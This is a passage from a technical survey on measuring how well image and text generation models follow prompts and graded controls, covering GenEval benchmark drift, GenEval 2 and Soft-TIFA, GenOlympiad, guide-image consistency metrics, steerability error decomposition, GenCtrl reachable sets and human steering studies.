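For the two oldest models, GenEval scores are within about 3 points of human scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the newest, the GenEval score is 17.7 points too low. Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap *benchmark drift*. It is much larger than the gains of 2 or 3 points that papers typically report on GenEval, and it changes the ranking. People rank Gemini first, but its GenEval score is lower than those of Qwen-Image and Bagel.

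This seems to happen because the detector learned what objects look like from COCO's photographs. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel generated a good dining table in a different style, GenEval marked it as missing.

When GenEval was released, it disagreed with annotators on about one image in six, but it wrongly passed about as many images as it wrongly failed, so the errors roughly cancelled out in the average. With newer models, most of its errors are good images that it wrongly fails, so the average is now too low.

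A later audit supports this. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) built *EPIC*, a system that checks its own pictures and edits or redraws those that fail. It scored 90% on GenEval, with 227 pictures marked as failures. They showed those pictures to GPT-5.5, which accepted 190. Typically, the detector had missed a stop sign or a baseball bat, or CLIP had classified a red apple as pink. If GPT-5.5 was right every time, the system's true score was about 98%.

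Mun and colleagues warn that 190 out of 227 is not the rate at which GenEval fails good pictures, because the audit included only pictures that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 can also be wrong, but even if it was wrong about a third of the 190, more than half of the 227 failures would still be GenEval's mistakes.

The drift also hid that the test had become too easy. With rewritten prompts, human raters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 96.7%, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. Researchers still report GenEval scores. *RAISE* (2026), published about three months after the drift study, reports an overall score of 0.94 as a leading result and describes GenEval as correlating strongly with human judgement, which was a fair description in 2023 but no longer is.

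### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues' replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts made from templates. Half of its 40 objects come from outside COCO, and the prompts ask for up to seven of an object. Each prompt has three to ten *atoms*, which are the objects, numbers, attributes and relations that the picture must show correctly. The prompt about cups has six, and "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten.

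Models do well on individual atoms but badly on whole prompts. Text generators show a similar pattern when they have to meet many constraints at once. In the human ratings, the best model, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of the atoms right but 35.8% of the prompts. The leading models made few errors on objects and attributes. Most errors were in counting, positions and actions such as one animal chasing another.

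To score these prompts automatically, Kamath and colleagues combined TIFA with VQAScore in a method called *Soft-TIFA*. Templates supply one question per atom, so none can go missing, and the vision model's probability for the correct answer replaces a plain right or wrong. If $p_i$ is the probability for atom $i$ and there are $N$ atoms, the two scores are

$$\text{atom level} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{prompt level} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

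The prompt-level score is a geometric mean, so one low value lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Suppose the vision model gives the two-cup picture 0.98 on five atoms and 0.05 on the number. The atom-level score is then 0.83 and the prompt-level score is 0.60.

Soft-TIFA is good at ranking correct images above incorrect ones. On GenEval 2, its prompt-level score did this 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA, all using the same vision model. But the score overstates how many images are correct, because an image that clearly fails can still get 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image averaged 44.6% on the prompt-level score, while people judged only 31.0% of its images fully correct.

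Soft-TIFA's scores may also drift less from human judgments as newer image models appear. Kamath and colleagues tested three vision models of different ages as judges. With VQAScore, each judge's scores matched human judgments well for image models older than the judge and less well for newer ones. The drop was smaller with Soft-TIFA, perhaps because a simple question about one object, such as a cup, depends less on the style of the whole picture. The researchers accept that Soft-TIFA could still drift over a longer period and recommend regularly checking its scores against human judgments.

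Newer systems have already made large gains on GenEval 2. Mun and colleagues' method raised the prompt-level score of one image model, FLUX.2-Klein-9B, from 34.2% to 71.5%. The benefit was much less clear outside the benchmark's templated prompts. When 25 volunteers compared the method's pictures with the model's first attempts on 200 more varied prompts, they preferred the method's pictures for matching the prompt 54.1% of the time (counting ties as half), which was not a statistically significant difference.

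Other researchers have trained judges for this task. Marjit and colleagues trained small models on 250,000 examples marked by a much larger model. For *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), Li, Hu and colleagues trained a judge on the ratings of 80 experts from art academies. Its ranking of image models had a correlation of 0.92 with the experts' ranking, where 1 is perfect. Li and Hu's team argues that leading models have largely mastered basic prompt-following, which may be true for short prompts like GenEval's, but the GenEval 2 results make this hard to accept for prompts that combine several requirements.

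### GenOlympiad and drawn evidence

In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) looked for prompts that the leading models still fail. Their October 2026 benchmark has 801 prompts, averaging about 200 words, that cover nine abilities. These include large quantities, readable text, physical consistency, spatial reasoning and "latent computation", where the model has to work out something that the prompt doesn't state. One prompt requires 23 dice that add up to 131, and another requires a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun.

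Each prompt has its own marking program, which Claude Opus 5 wrote from human instructions. The program starts with easy *gating questions*, such as whether there are many dice and whether their top faces are visible. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers these questions, and the picture scores zero if it fails any of them. If it passes them all, the program moves on to the hard questions, about two per prompt.

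For 557 of the 801 tasks, the checker has to draw its evidence on the picture before it can answer the hard questions. It draws a box around each of the dice, for example, and for the compass it extends the needle as a line and traces the outline of the sun. The vision model then checks the drawing, for example to see whether the line lies along the needle. If it doesn't, the checker tries again, up to a limit. Once the drawing is good enough, an ordinary program counts the boxes, adds up the dice or tests whether the line meets the sun.

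This makes the marking deterministic, in that the same boxes always give the same result. For the cups, the program would count three boxes and compare their positions with the plate's. GenEval works in much the same way but is limited to a fixed list of objects.

To check the marking, Hu and colleagues recruited 41 people and had three of them answer each of 365 questions. The checker agreed with the majority 95.3% of the time. On 117 hard questions that needed drawn evidence, agreement was 68.4% when the vision model answered directly and 91.5% when it drew the evidence first. In 13 of its 17 disagreements with people, the checker failed an answer that they had passed, so it still tends to be too strict. It also needs a lot of computation, averaging almost 60 calls to the vision model per picture.

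A picture's *strict* score is 100 if it passes every hard question and 0 otherwise, while the *relaxed* score gives partial credit. These are averages over all the tasks that the checker could mark:

| System | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing code | 37.5 | 52.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
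| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 | 10.3 |

Google's Nano Banana Pro is clearly the best of the image models given the original prompts. Second place depends on which score is used, and the strict scores of Seedream 5.0 Pro and GPT-Image-2.5 are too close to separate. A second run of GPT-Image-2.5 gave 14.2 instead of 14.9.

The top three rows show that many of the failures do not come from the drawing itself. GPT-Image-2.5's overall strict score more than doubled when GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote the prompts. On latent computation, the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8, presumably because the language model had worked out the answer and written it into the prompt. But on spatial reasoning, where the difficulty is more in the drawing, it fell from 18.4 to 12.5. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built to rewrite prompts, left the overall score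 almost unchanged at 15.1.

GPT-6 Astra, also a language model, did even better by writing a web page whose code draws the picture. To draw 23 dice, a program can repeat the same step 23 times. The pictures tend to be less attractive. GPT-4.1 rated them 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5, although Seedream 5.0 Pro got only 4.62. Code may already be the more controllable choice for diagrams with exact quantities.

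If the checker never produces a good drawing, Hu and colleagues leave the task out of the score. This avoids unreliable verdicts, but each model's average then covers a slightly different set of tasks. Omitted tasks are much more common for weak models, and some of the causes, such as illegible writing or the wrong objects, are faults in the picture. Counting those cases as failures would probably widen the gap between weak and strong models.

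The low scores also reflect how Hu and colleagues chose the prompts. They tried candidates on five models, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, and dropped the ones that were too easy. They acknowledge that this may lower those five models' scores, so the comparison between Nano Banana 2 (12.4) and Nano Banana Pro isn't entirely fair. Nano Banana Pro's strict score of 23.9 comes from deliberately difficult prompts, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model fails ordinary requests.

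### Checking a picture against a guide image

Words are a clumsy way to say exactly where things should go. Many image models therefore also accept a guide image, which sets the layout. Four kinds are common:

- An edge map shows the outlines of objects.
- A depth map shows how far each point is from the camera.
- A pose guide marks the joints of each person.
- A segmentation map labels every region with the kind of thing it contains, such as "plate" or "table".

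To test whether the model followed the guide, a researcher extracts the same kind of guide from the generated image and compares the two. For example, an edge detector traces the outlines in the image, and a program measures how closely they match the user's outlines. Xia, Hanspal and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Investigation of Spatially-Controlled Image Generation with Transformers*, call this match generation-control consistency. They found that pushing a model to follow its guide more strongly improves consistency but somewhat reduces image quality.

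The comparison depends on the type of guide. For segmentation, the usual measure is *intersection over union*, which divides the area that two regions share by the total area that they cover:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both regions}}{\text{area in either region}}$$

Suppose the guide puts the plate in a block of squares four wide and three high, and the model draws a plate of the same size one square too far to the right. The two blocks share 9 squares and together cover 15, so the IoU is 9/15 = 0.60. If the guide gives the cups 6 squares and the model fills those 6 plus 2 more, their IoU is 6/8 = 0.75. The *mean IoU* over the two classes is about 0.68. IoU is a fairly severe measure, since the plate scores only 0.60 even though it is the right size and only a quarter of its width out of place.

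For edges, the measure is the F1 score. Precision $P$ is the share of the output's edge pixels that are also in the guide, recall $R$ is the share of the guide's edge pixels that are also in the output, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

This is even more severe, because a one-pixel-wide line that moves sideways by one pixel no longer overlaps the original and scores 0, although no viewer would notice the shift.

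For depth, the program takes the difference between the two maps at each of the $n$ pixels, on a scale from 0 to 255, and computes the root mean square error (RMSE), for which lower is better:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \hat{d}_i)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the depth in the guide and $\hat{d}_i$ is the depth in the output. For poses, *mean average precision* is higher when every person is found with their joints close to the right places, and missing or extra people lower it.

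All these scores include the extractor's own mistakes. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CPO*, show how much this matters by running each extractor on the real images that the guides came from. A real image fits its guide as well as any picture could, so the result, which they call the *oracle*, shows the score that a perfect generator could expect. The table sets it beside the scores of ControlNet, the system that made guide images popular, and of CPO, their own method:

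| Guide | Measure | ControlNet | CPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (ADE20K) | mean IoU, % | 32.55 | 44.81 | 55.07 |
| Pose (COCO-Pose) | mean average precision, % | 72.53 | 87.98 | 92.54 |
| Edges | F1, % | 34.65 | 39.28 | 100 |
| Depth | RMSE (lower is better) | 35.90 | 27.49 | 0 |

CPO scores 44.81 out of 100 on segmentation, about four-fifths of the score real photographs get from the same extractor. The real photographs also fall short of 100 because the extractor's output often differs from their hand-made labels. Lyu and colleagues therefore measure error as the distance from the real photographs' score (the oracle) rather than from 100.

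The oracle can also show that a test has stopped working. On HumanArt, a set of poses that come mostly from cartoons, one version of CPO scored 49.98 against the oracle's 50.03. The extractor detects poses in cartoons so poorly that the test has no room left to show an improvement, so the close scores don't mean that CPO places almost every figure correctly. Lyu and colleagues describe the oracle as an upper bound, but a generated picture could exceed it by being clearer to the extractor than the original.

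The oracle is perfect for edges and depth because the extractor that made the guide gives the same result when run again on the same photograph. Any mistakes the extractor makes therefore become part of the target. If the depth extractor treats a poster of a corridor as a real corridor, a model gets full marks for reproducing the false depth. These scores can therefore accurately measure consistency with the guide even when the guide misrepresents the scene.

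The extractor's settings also affect scores. Lyu and colleagues found that two research groups used different software and thresholds to detect edges, which can make their published scores inconsistent, so Lyu's team retested the rival models.

They also asked 15 people to choose which of three models' pictures best matched the guide, using 25 examples with soft edge maps and 25 with depth maps. On the soft edge maps, people chose CPO's picture 47.7% of the time and ControlNet++'s, the next most popular, 37.9% of the time. The two models' automatic scores were much closer, at 0.820 and 0.810 out of 1. People can apparently see a small difference in consistency, although 25 examples are too few to determine how small.

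Checking a picture against a guide image doesn't replace checking it against the prompt. An edge map could fix the positions of all three cups and the plate, but it contains no colour information, so a picture of three green cups could match it perfectly, whatever colour the prompt asked for.

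## Measuring degrees of control and the limits of what a user can reach

Many controls are a matter of degree. A teacher who asks for a "slightly more formal" text might get one that has hardly changed, one that is as formal as a contract, or one that has the right tone but is twice as long. A pass-or-fail check can't show how far each result was from the request, or reveal the unrequested change in length.

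### Texts as points on a map

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure both by treating every text as a point on a map, which they call a *goal-space*. Each axis is a property that a program can compute. They use four:

- Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade.
- Formality is the Heylighen–Dewaele score, which goes up with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and down with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
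- Lexical diversity is the average length of a stretch of text before its words become too repetitive.
- Length is the number of words.

These properties have different units, so Chang and colleagues rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1 across the middle 95% of 8,303 sample texts. For reading difficulty, 0 is grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9, so a step of 0.1 is about one school grade. For length, the same step is about 143 words.

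Suppose a text sits at 0.5 on reading difficulty and 0.5 on formality, and a user wants it harder to read but no more formal. The source is $z_0 = (0.5, 0.5)$ and the target is $z^* = (0.7, 0.5)$, which is about two grades higher. The model returns a text at $\hat z = (0.6, 0.6)$. The *steering error* is the straight-line distance between the output and the target:

$$\lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert = \sqrt{(0.7-0.6)^2 + (0.5-0.6)^2} \approx 0.14$$

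That number doesn't show what went wrong, so Chang and colleagues split the error in two. *Miscalibration* is the part that lies along the requested direction, as a fraction of the change the user wanted:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|(z^* - \hat z)\cdot(z^* - z_0)|}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert^2} = \frac{0.02}{0.04} = 0.5$$

The model made only half of the requested change. The other part is the side effect, here the extra formality. Chang and colleagues divide it by the distance that the text actually moved, and call the result *orthogonality*. "Side-effect share" is a plainer name:

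$$\text{side-effect share} = \frac{\text{distance from } \hat z \text{ to the line through } z_0 \text{ and } z^*}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert} = \frac{0.1}{0.141} \approx 0.71$$

A share of 0.71 means that the text moved equally far in the wanted and unwanted directions, not that 71% of the change was unwanted. An even split gives 0.71 rather than 0.5 because the two distances combine like the sides of a right triangle.

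The side-effect share can also mislead when the text barely changes, so it and miscalibration need to be read together. An output at (0.5, 0.51) gets a share of 1, the worst possible, for a tiny increase in formality. A model that returns the source unchanged has no side effects, but its miscalibration is 1 because it made none of the requested change.

### Why side effects persist

For their main test, Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps, and gave each one 32 targets, making 2,048 requests. Each target changed three of the four properties by 0.1 to 0.7 and left the fourth unchanged. They spread the targets evenly, so "more formal but shorter" came up about as often as "more formal and longer", even though real users request the second far more often.

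A template turned each target into words, using "slightly" for changes under 0.2 and "much" for changes over 0.5. Since "slightly" covers a range of values, the researchers grouped targets and outputs into the same ranges before scoring. They also had a judge model and a person screen out rewrites unrelated to the source, because a model could otherwise meet a request for harder text by returning any difficult text.

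GPT-4.1 had a median steering error of 0.429 and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.452. Choosing levels at random would give 0.770, so the models followed the requests, but loosely. Larger models were more accurate in the size of a change, with median miscalibration of 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved with model size, and even the best model had a median side-effect share of 0.718.

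One cause is that models change some properties together. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal too. Its median error was lower when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction (0.404) than in opposite directions (0.535). This is a problem for a hospital that wants a letter to be formal and easy to read.

Better prompts helped only with the size of the change. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding specific editing advice and removing an instruction to change nothing else cut miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe under every prompt. The instruction to change nothing else seems to have made the requested changes too small.

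Another approach is *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model writes N versions and a program keeps the one nearest the target. With four versions, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model in the test achieved with a single attempt. So the model can produce good rewrites, but it rarely does. Each further doubling of N, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

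Chang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for landing near the target. They used a simpler map with only reading difficulty and formality, and asked for a change in one of them at a time. These are averages over 1,024 requests:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
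| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training cut the steering error by 60%, but the side-effect share rose slightly, partly because the untrained model had copied the source word for word in 135 cases, which kept its side effects artificially low. In the last row, where side effects are the only target, they nearly vanish, but the model becomes worse than before at making the change the user asked for.

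After training, the gap in side effects between matching and opposing requests fell from 0.114 to 0.005, mainly because the share for matching requests got worse, rising from 0.216 to 0.322. The share for opposing requests barely moved, from 0.330 to 0.317. Chang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they report that training taught the model to control the two properties more independently.

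Some of the measured side effects come from the formulas. In one example, the trained model had to make a news story less formal. It changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and added so much filler that the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33. The Flesch–Kincaid formula adds 0.39 grades for every extra word per sentence, so the longer sentences raised the score by 3.9 grades. Shorter words lowered it by 1.2, for a final score of 12.6, up from 9.9. The test counts this as a side effect on reading difficulty, but few readers would find the chatty version almost three grades harder.

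Side effects also appear when researchers bypass the prompt and adjust a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how pushing one behaviour changed others, across 67 behaviours in three open models. Side effects were common and often one-way, meaning that pushing behaviour A changed B but pushing B did not change A in the same way. They were also largely predictable, which could help an operator decide what to test.

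### Reachable and controllable sets

Steering error measures how far a model's output is from the target, but a large error could mean that the prompt was poor or that no prompt would have worked. Apple's GenCtrl toolkit, from Cheng and colleagues, is designed to distinguish these cases. It builds on control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats.

The *reachable set* is everything a user could get from one starting context with the inputs allowed. As before, $x_0$ is the starting context, $u$ is the user's input and $h$ measures the output $x_t$. After $t$ turns, the reachable set is

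$$\mathcal{R}_t(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{some inputs } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \text{ give } h(x_t) = y \,\}$$

The *controllable set* contains only the values that are reachable from every starting context:

$$\mathcal{C}_t = \bigcap_{x_0} \mathcal{R}_t(x_0)$$

For the hospital that wants discharge letters below grade 7, each patient's record is a starting context. A model might write at that level for a patient with a broken wrist, but not for a transplant patient who takes a dozen drugs with long names. Grade 6 would then be reachable from the first record but not from the second, so it would not belong to the controllable set.

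Requiring a value to be reachable from every possible context is usually too strict, so Cheng and colleagues allow exceptions. Their *α-controllable set* contains the values reachable from at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of contexts, or 90% when $\alpha = 0.1$.

Nobody can try every prompt, so GenCtrl estimates these sets by sampling. It divides the range of values into $N$ bins. For example, a formality score from 0 to 1, with a tolerance of 0.1, gives 10 bins. It ignores any bin that the model hits with probability below $p$, because finding very rare outputs would take too many samples.

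The number of samples follows from a short argument. If a bin has probability at least $p$, one random request misses it with probability at most $1-p$, and $m$ independent requests all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep that below a chosen risk $\delta_R$, a tester needs

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta_R/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

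This is the bound for one starting context. The full procedure covers many:

1. Pick a starting context at random, such as one patient's record.
2. Send a randomly chosen request, continue the dialogue for $t$ turns and measure the final output.
3. Repeat the previous step $m$ times from the same context. The bins that the outputs hit form the estimated reachable set.
4. Do all of this for $k$ contexts, and keep only the bins that appear in every reachable set.

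If one context reaches bins 3 to 9, another reaches 4 to 10 and a third reaches 2 to 8, the estimate after three contexts is bins 4 to 8. Each new context can only shrink it. The number of contexts needed is

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\epsilon$ limits how much the estimate may contain that doesn't belong there, and $\delta_C$ is the risk of exceeding that limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = \delta_C = 0.05$, a tester needs 57 contexts.

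All 57 reachable sets have to be right at once, so the overall confidence is at least $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$. This makes the choice of $\delta_R$ more important than it looks. With 10 bins and $p = 0.05$:

| Risk per context, $\delta_R$ | Samples per context | Samples in total | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104 | 5,928 | about 5% |
| 0.0001 | 225 | 12,825 | about 94% |

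A 5% risk of error seems acceptable for one context, but it is too high to be useful when it applies to each of 57 contexts. Roughly doubling the number of samples solves this problem. GenCtrl can search for the combination of $\delta_R$ and $\delta_C$ that needs the fewest samples to give the confidence the tester wants.

Cheng and colleagues describe the estimate as having no false negatives, meaning that it never leaves out a value that belongs in the α-controllable set. This is true for values reachable from every context, but the estimate can leave out values that $\alpha$ allows to be unreachable from some contexts. For example, a value reachable from 95% of contexts belongs in the set when $\alpha = 0.1$. But it normally has to appear in all 57 samples to stay in the estimate, and the chance of that is only $0.95^{57}$, or about 5%. GenCtrl can therefore make a model look less controllable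 than it is under the definition. A tester who gets a bad result should check how many contexts failed before rejecting the model.

### Formality, counting, position and colour

To test control of formality, Cheng and colleagues used conversation openings as starting contexts and asked three small language models for stories at a set level, such as "25.65% formal". A trained classifier, which made some errors, scored each story. The model then received automatic feedback giving the score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. With only the instruction in the prompt, no model covered the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples added, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

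The feedback often failed to bring the model closer to the target. When prompted for 96.31% formality, Qwen3-4B wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. After feedback that this was too formal, it replaced "at once" with "immediately", then "without delay", then "at once" again. These scores are within the tolerance of 0.1, so the misses are harmless here, but the model was clearly swapping phrases without matching them to the formality scale.

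Among versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered steadily more of the formality range. But with one instruction and no examples, even the largest missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

Success on one task was a poor guide to another. Gemma3-4B could hit 80% of the requested lengths for a string of 1 to 10 characters and 61% of the range for average word length, where Qwen3-4B managed 7%. Yet Qwen3-4B was perfect at producing an odd or even number on request, and Gemma3-4B was not. (The word-length prompt contained a mistake. One of its five examples, "Stop redistribution!", supposedly averages 10 letters a word but averages 9.)

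Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for 0 to 20 objects of 80 kinds on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, usually drew more objects when asked for more, with a median correlation above 0.9 between the number requested and the number drawn. But its count was off by a median of 3.52. Every request started from the same empty context, so the test measures what a user can reach from that context. It doesn't show whether an earlier conversation would change the result.

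Placing one object was harder. The prompts asked for it in a corner or the centre, but the models tended to put it in the centre regardless. FLUX-s produced objects in all five positions, but often not in the one requested.

The colour saturation test shows that a model can be controllable by the study's definition but not in the everyday sense. FLUX-s and another image model, SDXL, produced pictures across the whole range from grey to vivid, which makes them fully controllable by that definition. But the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so a user who asked for 80% could get almost anything. The study's main text calls saturation "not controllable", while the caption of its results calls these two models "theoretically controllable".

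Both descriptions make sense, because a value counts as reachable if any request leads to it, even a request for something else. Full coverage means suitable inputs exist, but a user still has to find them. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report the correlation and the average miss, which a tester needs to know whether asking for a value is a good way to get it.

GenCtrl's guarantees hold only for the inputs, starting contexts and checker that the tester chose. If a hospital samples records from its heart ward, the guarantees don't cover its children's ward. An output value that users never reach with one prompt template might be easy to reach with different wording.

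The method also needs many more samples when several properties matter at once. Ten bins for each of Chang and colleagues' four properties would make 10,000 combinations. If the model produced them all equally often, $p$ could be no higher than 0.0001, and testing a single starting context would take about 122,000 samples at $\delta_R = 0.05$. Real properties tend to be correlated, so fewer combinations occur. Cheng and colleagues suggest using coarse regions, such as "safe" and "unsafe", when the full grid is too large. Coarse regions are probably enough for the operators of many products.

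### What people manage to get

Both of these tests use templates to write the requests, so they leave out the person at the keyboard. Vafa and colleagues put that person at the centre. They start from how much a user values each output, written as a reward $r(x)$. Let $r_X^*$ be the reward of the best output imaginable, $r_S^*$ the reward of the best output that the model can produce, and $r(h)$ the reward of the output $h$ that the user ends up with. The user's total loss is $r_X^* - r(h)$. Adding and subtracting $r_S^*$ splits it into two parts:

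$$r_X^* - r(h) = \underbrace{(r_X^* - r_S^*)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r_S^* - r(h))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Suppose an airline's designer would give the ideal poster 10 points. The model's best possible poster would get 8, and the designer's own attempts with the model would get up to 5. The producibility gap is 2 and the steerability gap is 3, so this designer would gain more from a better way to direct the model than from a model that can draw more things.

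In practice, nobody knows what the best possible poster would be, and users can't always say what they want. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by having the model generate a picture and asking a person to make the same model reproduce it. The reward is how closely the person's result matches that picture. Because the model can produce the picture, the producibility gap is zero, and any remaining difference is the steerability gap.

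This test covered ten image models, including DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. Altogether, 277 people worked on 554 goal pictures, with five attempts at each. Other people then rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, and would have been "very satisfied" with only 10%.

Practice helped only a little. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Poor prompts were only part of the problem. In 54% of cases, raters thought a person's first prompt described the goal picture better than it described the picture the model made from it. By the fifth prompt this had risen to 62%, which suggests that people got better at describing the goal but the models' pictures didn't improve as much.

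Vafa and colleagues also checked how much of the improvement came from learning. They had GPT-4o write variations of a person's first prompt without showing it the goal picture or any results, then compared the best picture from these variations with the person's best. With the same number of attempts as the person, GPT-4o achieved 52% of the human improvement, and with 20 attempts it achieved 87%. Much of the apparent skill at prompting may therefore come from having several tries, as with best-of-N sampling.

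Text gave similar results. In a smaller study, 62 people tried to get language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reproduce 118 rewritten headlines without using any words the rewrite had added. Raters were very satisfied less than a fifth of the time, and the last attempt beat the first in 47% of comparisons, no better than chance.

Reproducing a particular picture is an unusually strict goal. A designer who needs a poster of a beach would accept thousands of different beaches, so the 60% figure doesn't measure the share of ordinary users who end up dissatisfied. The headline task is also harder than real editing because it prohibits using the target's words. The comparisons between first and last attempts are more informative, since they show that trying again helps little even when a solution certainly exists.

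The interface also affects how well users can steer a model. In another experiment with 500 people, users wrote one prompt and then chose between the current picture and two suggested variations. When the researchers had trained the system to suggest useful variations, the average improvement was more than double that from rewriting prompts. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from asking users visual questions about what they want. A steerability score therefore describes a model together with its controls, and an operator can sometimes raise it without changing the model. The interface is likely to matter for patients too, many of whom have trouble getting useful answers from a chatbot.

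### Three meanings of control

The three methods can give opposite verdicts on the same model because they define control differently:

| Method | Control means that | Who or what writes the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | the output lands near the target and other properties stay put | a template that names the wanted changes |
| Cheng and colleagues | some input reaches each value from nearly every starting context | a template with random values, plus automatic feedback |
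| Vafa and colleagues | a person gets close to an output that the model can produce | people |

An image model that ignores the requested saturation and picks one at random would count as fully controllable under GenCtrl because it covers the whole range, but its steering error would be about as bad as guessing. The results are reversed for a model that can draw only one picture, which has a steerability gap of zero but covers only one bin of GenCtrl's range.

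The hospital could use GenCtrl's approach to find records for which no approved prompt produces a letter below a grade 7 reading level. Measuring steering error would show whether simplifying the letters also changes their tone or length. If nurses will write the prompts, only a study with nurses would show how well that works.

### Results from newer models

All three studies used models that are small or have since been replaced. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of any of them on the leading models of late 2026, but related tests on somewhat newer models show that degrees are still difficult to control.

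In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer 98 scientific questions at five levels, from college student to senior researcher. They checked whether each version was more complex than the one before. The best model for jargon, Claude Sonnet 4.5, increased the share of unfamiliar words at all four steps for only 46% of the questions. On the last step, from postdoctoral to senior researcher, it increased jargon 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Length was much easier to control. DeepSeek-V3.1 made every version longer than the previous one for 99% of the questions.

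Panigrahi and August preferred to measure complexity by jargon, citing earlier work that found the Flesch–Kincaid score unreliable. Their Flesch–Kincaid results showed the same pattern, though, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the failure. Some of the levels may be too close together. Ten of the 16 people who tried an early version said the levels needed to be more distinct, and it isn't obvious how a text for a postdoctoral researcher should differ from one for a senior researcher.

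Putting a number in the prompt doesn't always give users more control. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compared instructions such as "formality: 2/7" with a method that directly adjusts how strongly an attribute shapes the text as the model writes it. For some attributes, the number in the prompt had almost no effect, measured at 0.10 for tense and 0.17 for anger, compared with 0.99 and 0.81 for direct adjustment. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control also gets worse as the requested behaviour becomes more specific.

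One response is to stop relying on the prompt. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* that training can't anticipate every context a model will meet, so reliable control needs a mechanism that measures and corrects the model's behavior as it runs. (Amo Alonso also worked on GenCtrl.) The feedback in the formality test was a crude version of this, and it often overshot.

In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked models for passages in one of five reading bands, most of them two grades wide. They scored each passage by the average of four readability formulas. With a single prompt, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each hit the right band 31.6% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 21.1% of the time.

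The second test put the model in a loop with a program that scores the passage and prompts the model to replace words, restructure sentences or both. The program accepts an edit only if the score moves towards the target band and enough of the source's names, numbers and keywords remain. After at most five rounds, and two on average, 92.5% to 98.8% of passages were in the target band. The comparison with the single prompt is imperfect because the loop started from existing passages and the single prompt started from nothing, but two models were used in both tests and showed equally large improvements.

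As Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues acknowledge, the loop optimises the same score used to judge its success, so the result shows that it can control a formula's output, not how hard people find the text. Its content check is also looser than a hospital could accept. The check weights surviving names at 0.45, numbers at 0.35 and keywords at 0.20, with a basic pass mark of 0.72. A passage that kept every name and keyword but lost four of its five numbers would score exactly 0.72. The average in the tests was much higher, at 0.92 to 0.93, but a discharge letter would still need a separate check that the dose is right.

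## Checking that control does not cost output quality

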